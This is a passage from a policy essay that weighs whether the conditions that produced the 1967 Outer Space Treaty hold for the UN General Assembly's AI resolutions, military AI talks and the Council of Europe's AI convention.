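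But human rights treaties are different because every government is capable of torturing people, so they don't depend on the consent of a small group. If Uruguay bans torture, people in Uruguay may benefit whatever other governments do. A treaty against orbital weapons that only Uruguay and similar countries had joined would have protected nobody, because they had no means of putting a bomb in orbit. A treaty can therefore exist without the consent of the capable states, but it needs their consent to restrain something that only they can do. The Moon Agreement, for example, lacks that consent and restrains very little.

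The Assembly's 2022 resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles has the same problem. Volynskaya (2023), in *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms*, counted 35 states that had pledged by September 2023 not to conduct such tests. She argues that many of these pledges might legally bind the states that made them, since only Germany expressly said its own did not. But of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States had made the pledge, while Russia, China and India had not.

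States can more easily accept a treaty without inspections when it requires them to give up little. They do sometimes give up a lot. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and they eventually scrapped nearly 2,700, but that treaty had inspectors. Without inspectors, each side in 1967 needed to believe that the other had little reason to cheat and that cheating would do little harm. Asking states to give up little therefore helps in general, and is close to necessary when nobody can inspect. However much they give up, the capable states seem to need either a way to check compliance or the ability to live with some undetected cheating.

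This can also change after a treaty is in force. When the Pentagon told senators that a few hidden bombs in orbit would not be a significant threat, it was thinking of bombs aimed at the ground, and there were far fewer satellites to damage. Cotterell puts the number of working satellites today at about 15,800, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, as David reports, fears the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands" of them, so even one undetected weapon now matters a great deal. Such a weapon may also now be more useful to a country that depends on satellites less than its opponents do, and that country would give up more by not deploying one. Researchers are working on the inspection problem, and Gough (2026), in *Detecting Atomic Weapons in Space*, describes a proposed method for detecting a nuclear weapon in orbit, but governments have not agreed to use one.

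Every declaration in the table that led to a treaty also had a treaty mandate, but this doesn't show that a mandate is necessary, because governments tend to grant one once they already want a treaty. In 1948 and 1970, the Assembly arranged for treaty talks on the day it adopted the declaration, and it had asked for a convention on racial discrimination before the declaration on that subject was finished. The mandate for general space principles was weak and turned out not to matter. Satellite television had a decade of talks, the same drafting committee and an agenda item with "convention" in its title, yet no treaty followed. A mandate and a drafting body do save time once the states that matter are willing.

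The deadline set by the approaching Moon landings was helpful in the same way. There was no such deadline for the conventions on racial discrimination, which took two years, or torture, which took nine. Without the Moon landings, the United States and the Soviet Union might have signed much the same space treaty a few years later, or left the 1963 texts as they were.

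## Do the UN's AI resolutions meet the conditions that held for space?

On a hopeful reading, the space precedent shows that rivals can agree even when war seems close. In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020) observed that governments concluded the Outer Space Treaty at a time "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world", and thought people working on AI should take heart from it. Harding, who has been head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, also saw the treaty's limited scope as a strength, because governments settled what they could before anyone reached the Moon instead of waiting until they could predict every problem.

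Her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*, puts more emphasis on leadership. She argues that Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were willing to balance national defence against international cooperation, and that the United States now has another chance to lead. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he quotes her description of AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms" and says she is exaggerating. He saw little hope of such leadership in President Donald Trump's second term, and he thinks the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies.

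Harding's comparison shows that hostile powers can make treaties, but the danger of the period explains little about why they made this one. American officials made no progress when they raised a weapons ban during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreement came only after relations had improved. The five conditions that favoured the space treaty are therefore a better guide for AI: prior agreement among the capable states, restraint that required little sacrifice, willingness to accept a ban without inspection, a treaty mandate with a body to carry it out, and a deadline.

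### What the Assembly has asked for

The table lists the Assembly's main general texts on AI, with votes given as for, against and abstaining. None of the four adopted resolutions contains a treaty mandate.

| Text | Vote | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | No vote taken | Safe and trustworthy civilian AI |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | No vote taken | Helping developing countries build and use AI |
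| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Collecting governments' views on military AI |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No vote taken | A scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | 79–57–47, in committee | The UN's role in civilian AI |

Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), was the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored the resolution, according to UN News (2024). The closest it comes to a prohibition is a call on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights.

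Resolution 78/265 calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but each government can decide which risks are undue. Most of its other paragraphs encourage states to do things "in line with their national priorities", such as testing systems for risks before releasing them. Resolution 1884 also called on states to refrain, in its case from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and everyone could tell what that meant. The 1963 Principles Declaration specified which states would be liable for damage, and the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty could copy that sentence almost unchanged. Drafters of an AI treaty would find little in Resolution 78/265 to reuse in this way.

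China introduced Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The resolution is about money, training and technology for poorer countries, and its one concrete request to the UN is for a report on the difficulties these countries face. Both 2024 resolutions on civilian AI expressly exclude military uses.

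### A divided vote in November 2026

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The Коммерсантъ article also lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

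The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI and supports the panel and the Global Dialogue. According to EconoTimes, the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the matter. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted against it. On the other side, Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

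The vote was much closer than the 1982 vote on satellite television. But it probably exaggerates the disagreement over substance, since many opponents objected to how Russia had put the text forward. It is better evidence of how the method differed from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their text privately and then let others sponsor it. In 2026, Russia took a text to the committee without first winning over the United States or any of its main allies.

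### Have Washington and Beijing agreed on anything?

The US and Chinese governments matter most because their countries' companies make the most capable AI models. In 2024 each let the other's resolution pass without a vote, and China's text reaffirmed the American one. The two governments therefore agreed to some extent, but on aims so general that neither had to change what it was doing.

The American position has since changed. In August 2025, the Assembly set up the scientific panel by consensus. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the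 United States and Paraguay. China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that China published a "Xiong'an Vision" in October 2026 calling for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. The two powers therefore disagree about whether the UN should deal with civilian AI governance at all. The superpowers of the 1960s disagreed about many things, but both found the Assembly a convenient place to record a deal.

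The United States and China agree most clearly on a narrow military point. When President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This looks much like 1963, when the two states able to put bombs in orbit both said they did not intend to. But the Assembly turned those intentions into Resolution 1884 within weeks, and nothing similar followed the Lima statement. Biden left office two months later. The statement also covers only the final decision, so it leaves room for AI in the systems that detect an attack and advise a president how to respond.

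### What restraint would cost, and who could check it

States give up little by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, because few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to use them. Limits on building the most capable AI systems would require a much larger sacrifice. The American delegate who opposed the panel said that technologies such as AI "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". A government that believes this will not readily accept a limit on its own companies. Chesterman notes that most states outside the European Union have been wary even of domestic AI laws, for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad.

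Whether the conditions that held for space also hold for AI depends on the rule. Governments could probably agree to label AI-generated images or share accident reports without giving up much. Such agreements would be useful, but most people who hope for binding law on dangerous AI have much more in mind.

Compliance is harder to check for AI than it was for space, where checking was already hard. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from outside whether the computers are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Once a model exists, anyone with the files can copy it and run it elsewhere. Chesterman contrasts this with nuclear energy, which needs particular materials, and with atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide. He expects AI weapons to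 be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

Inspectors inside the data centres could learn more. But governments and companies would want to keep inspectors away from their best models, much as American officials once wanted to protect their spy satellites.

Kennedy could accept a ban without inspection because a few hidden bombs in orbit would not have changed the balance of power. Governments do not know whether the same is true of a hidden AI project. They might tolerate the risk if a secret training run would give a rival only a small or short lead in weapons or cyberattacks, but not if the lead could be decisive. A cautious government would presumably plan for a rival gaining a decisive lead.

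### Does it matter that companies are in the lead?

Unlike the space race, the AI race is run by companies rather than governments, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. Chesterman cites a Stanford University count showing that industry released all but three of the several dozen significant machine learning models of 2022. Harding concedes that the space treaty does not account for what private firms can now do, and says its drafters did not expect firms ever to have the resources for space exploration.

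The 1963 compromise let companies into space on condition that a government authorized them, supervised them and took responsibility for them. Lawyers could write much the same rule for AI. The biggest training runs take place in buildings on some state's territory, and that state can require a licence for them.

The rule would fit less well once training is over. A satellite stays on one state's register for as long as it flies, but someone can download an openly published model in Brazil, alter it in Vietnam and use it against a bank in Kenya. It is not obvious which government should have supervised the model. Drafters would have to decide this, as the 1963 drafters did for liability. The Assembly has not tried to do so in its AI resolutions. Resolution 78/265 "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws", which companies already had to do.

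The United States accepted responsibility for private spaceflight when there was hardly any, but with AI it would be accepting responsibility for some of the largest companies in the world. Chesterman describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" by technology firms, but he also points out that China broke up some of its own between 2020 and 2023, wiping trillions of dollars off their value. A determined state can control its companies. The objection is therefore more about whether the governments concerned would accept the consequences of making private firms comply than about whether international law can reach them.

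### The missing mandate and the missing Moon landing

The Assembly came closest to a mandate in the negotiations over Resolution 79/325, but negotiators then weakened the text in stages. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the June 2025 draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft, published by the United Nations (2025), provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The final text provides for "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings".

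Even the abandoned version would have produced only another non-binding text, so the Assembly was still one step behind on AI compared with its position on space in December 1963, when it recommended that states consider a treaty.

The new bodies also don't look much like a drafting committee. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes one main report a year, which must be "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, whereas delegates to the Legal Subcommittee that drafted the space treaty could negotiate over a text for weeks. Both new bodies deal only with civilian AI, and the Assembly can decide in its 2027–28 session whether they continue.

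The missing mandate is probably more a symptom of the major powers' reluctance than a cause of the lack of an AI treaty. The space treaty's own mandate was weak, and the superpowers went ahead once they wanted a treaty. If Washington and Beijing wanted one on AI, they could have a mandate within a session.

Governments are paying attention to AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the president of the Assembly counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the general debate of September 2026, compared with five four years earlier. More of them spoke about AI than about climate change. But the only date on the UN's calendar is the review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on digital policy, in the session that opens in September 2027. The "common understandings" are supposed to be ready for that review, but diplomats can postpone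 it, which they could not do with a Moon landing.

It also helped that the landings had not yet happened, so no government had territory on the Moon to give up. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms, by contrast, are already everywhere and that businesses increasingly depend on them. Chesterman recalls that when Eisenhower spoke to the UN about atomic energy in 1953, people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He sees no comparably vivid evidence of harm from AI. An accident could perhaps create the urgency, but he worries that institutions that might have prevented the first real AI emergency will come too late even for the second.

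### Military AI as the closest test

The military talks are the closest current test, because they concern specific acts that governments control directly. For about a decade they dealt mostly with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack a target without human intervention. According to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the discussion widened in 2023 to AI in targeting, planning and intelligence.

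The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general was 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). It affirms that existing international law applies to military AI, much as the Assembly affirmed in 1961 that international law applies in space. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and list the rules that people have proposed. The United States co-sponsored the October 2024 draft, and Russia was one of the two states that voted against it. China's reply to the request for views, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), called for "consensus through dialogue and cooperation" on regulating military AI.

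American support did not last. In November 2025, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it, although the United States had affirmed human control of nuclear decisions in Lima a year earlier. Both also opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the committee approved by 156 votes to 5. Because two of the world's leading military powers were among the five, the vote does not show overwhelming support for a treaty.

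The nuclear vote is the more discouraging of the two. Human control over nuclear weapons seems the easiest AI rule for governments to accept. If the nuclear powers will not let the Assembly recommend even that in its own words, they may object less to the content of a rule than to other countries writing it.

The autonomous weapons talks have gone further, but outside the Assembly. They are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023, the parties gave a group of government experts until the treaty's 2026 review conference to formulate elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

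Autonomous weapons have a drafting body, a timetable and something close to a mandate, which is more than civilian AI has. American reluctance would not necessarily prevent a treaty, since the United States wanted a non-binding text on orbital weapons in 1963 and signed a treaty in 1967. But orbital bombs were of little military use, while armies at war already want drones that can find a target after an enemy has jammed their radio link. A ban would also be very hard to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without a human approving its attacks, and the difference may be a software setting. Deadlines have not helped much so far, including the one Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in 2023, when he called for a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026.

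### A treaty made somewhere else

Governments can make binding rules on AI without waiting for the General Assembly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force, and it had not received them by the end of 2025.

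The convention is a binding treaty that did not develop from a General Assembly declaration. Its negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out the difficult subjects. National defence is outside its scope, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security. Governments can either apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other appropriate measures, which is a looser duty than the authorization and continuing supervision that space law requires.

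Treaties of this kind also leave out most of the world. Mills reports that the UN's advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly developing countries, had no part in any of seven prominent international efforts on AI governance. The 28 countries that drafted the Outer Space Treaty were also a small group, but they included both states that could have put a bomb in orbit. China did not help draft the Council of Europe's convention and has not signed it.
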